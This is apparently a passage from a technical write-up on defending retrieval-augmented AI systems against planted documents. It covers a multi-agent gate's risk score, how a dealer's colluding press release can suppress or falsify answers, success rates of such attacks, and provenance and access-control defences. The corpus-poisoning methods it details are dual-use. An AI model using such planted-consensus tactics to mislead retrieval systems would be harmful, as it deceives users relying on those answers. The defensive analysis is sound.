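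1. The extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short claims with their sources. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes Coltsfoot, supports, sleep.
2. The auditor scores the risk of each claim and rejects it if the score is above 0.65.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient, insufficient or in conflict.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims only.

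The auditor's score is

risk = I × (1 − S)

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same thing, from other documents, that agree with it. A claim is therefore risky if it has a large influence and little support. Suppose the search returns C and H, and that I is 0.9 for every claim. The dealer can also plant a press release, J, that repeats the figure in H.

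| Passages | Risk of C (9 failures) | Risk of H (2 failures) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and H | 0.90, rejected | 0.90, rejected | no answer |
| C, H and J | 0.90, rejected | 0.45, accepted | "2 of 250" |

One planted passage withholds the true answer, and two replace it with a false one.

In the tests, the attacker knew the type of search and the family of language model, but not the model's weights. With one planted document per question, the system endorsed the false claim 2.1% of the time across five datasets, compared with 27.5% for plain RAG. That average is uncertain, because the rate on SciFact was 2.0% for one sample of questions and 26.5% for another. When the attacker planted documents that supported each other, 63.3% of the attacks got through the whole system.

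Out of every 100 questions without planted documents, Cordon-MAS answered only 60, about 49 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly, while plain RAG gave about 53 right answers and 47 wrong ones. That is a good trade where a refusal is acceptable, although Cordon-MAS took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. It answered the smallest share on HotpotQA, 40%, because its extractor handles each document separately and cannot connect facts across them.

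### What text alone can establish

A verifier that receives only text cannot distinguish between identical passages from different writers. If the dealer writes exactly what a genuine revised report would contain, neither a better prompt nor a stronger model will help. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes a similar point, that a defence based only on surface text relies on material the attacker controls.

A gate that reads only the text can check whether the passages would answer the question if they were genuine, and whether they agree. It can also catch careless planting and claims that contradict well-known facts. It cannot establish that the revised report exists, or that H and J have different authors. Yu and colleagues accept that once an attacker controls every retrieved source, nothing inside the collection distinguishes collusion from real consensus.

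### Provenance, access control and independent sources

One thesis tested a filter based on provenance, the record of where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it. The filter admitted text only from documents on an approved list, identified by digital fingerprints. The thesis compared it with an answer check, which used an entailment model and withheld any answer the model could not confirm from the cited evidence. Planted passages targeted 72 of the test questions but not the other 78.

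| Defence | Attacker's value given | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions right | Other questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Attacks succeeded least often against the system that used both, but it refused most of the attacked questions and answered few of the others correctly. A test of any gate should therefore report refusals and ordinary accuracy alongside attack success.

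The provenance filter did not check whether a document was true, so it would also exclude a genuine report that nobody had added to the list. In a further test, leaving a real amendment off the list did not reduce accuracy, but only because its wording still reached the generator through summaries in the system's knowledge graph. Some planted claims reached the generator the same way. Provenance therefore has to cover a document and everything derived from it, including summaries and stored answers.

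Tests like this can overstate how useful provenance is. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that if only planted text is labelled "untrusted", the label identifies the attack perfectly. In a real company, some genuine documents arrive through untrusted channels, and an attacker may have a trusted account.

Access control limits who can add or change documents. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) recommends giving AI agents read-only access to the databases they search. Attackers could still tamper with documents through other routes, such as the process that loads new documents, an administrator's account or a compromised supplier. The paper also proposes a signed record linking each item to the event that created or changed it. For the pump manufacturer, such a record could show that H came from a dealer and not from the test department, but not whether the test department had counted correctly.

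Independent sources help with that problem if the gate counts them by who controls them. H and J came from the same dealer, so J should add no support to H, and H's risk score would return to 0.90. C comes from the manufacturer and E from an outside auditor. If each organisation controls its own document store, an attacker would have to get into both stores to make the two reports agree on a false figure.

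The order of the checks matters when an attack aims to stop the system from answering. Mohanty and colleagues suggest filtering by provenance before measuring whether passages agree. The gate would then drop H before it could cause a retry or a refusal, and report the two counts from C and E. Nobody can keep a list of approved sources for the whole web, but a gate that searches the web could let an unknown page trigger one extra search but not block, on its own, an answer that trusted sources support.
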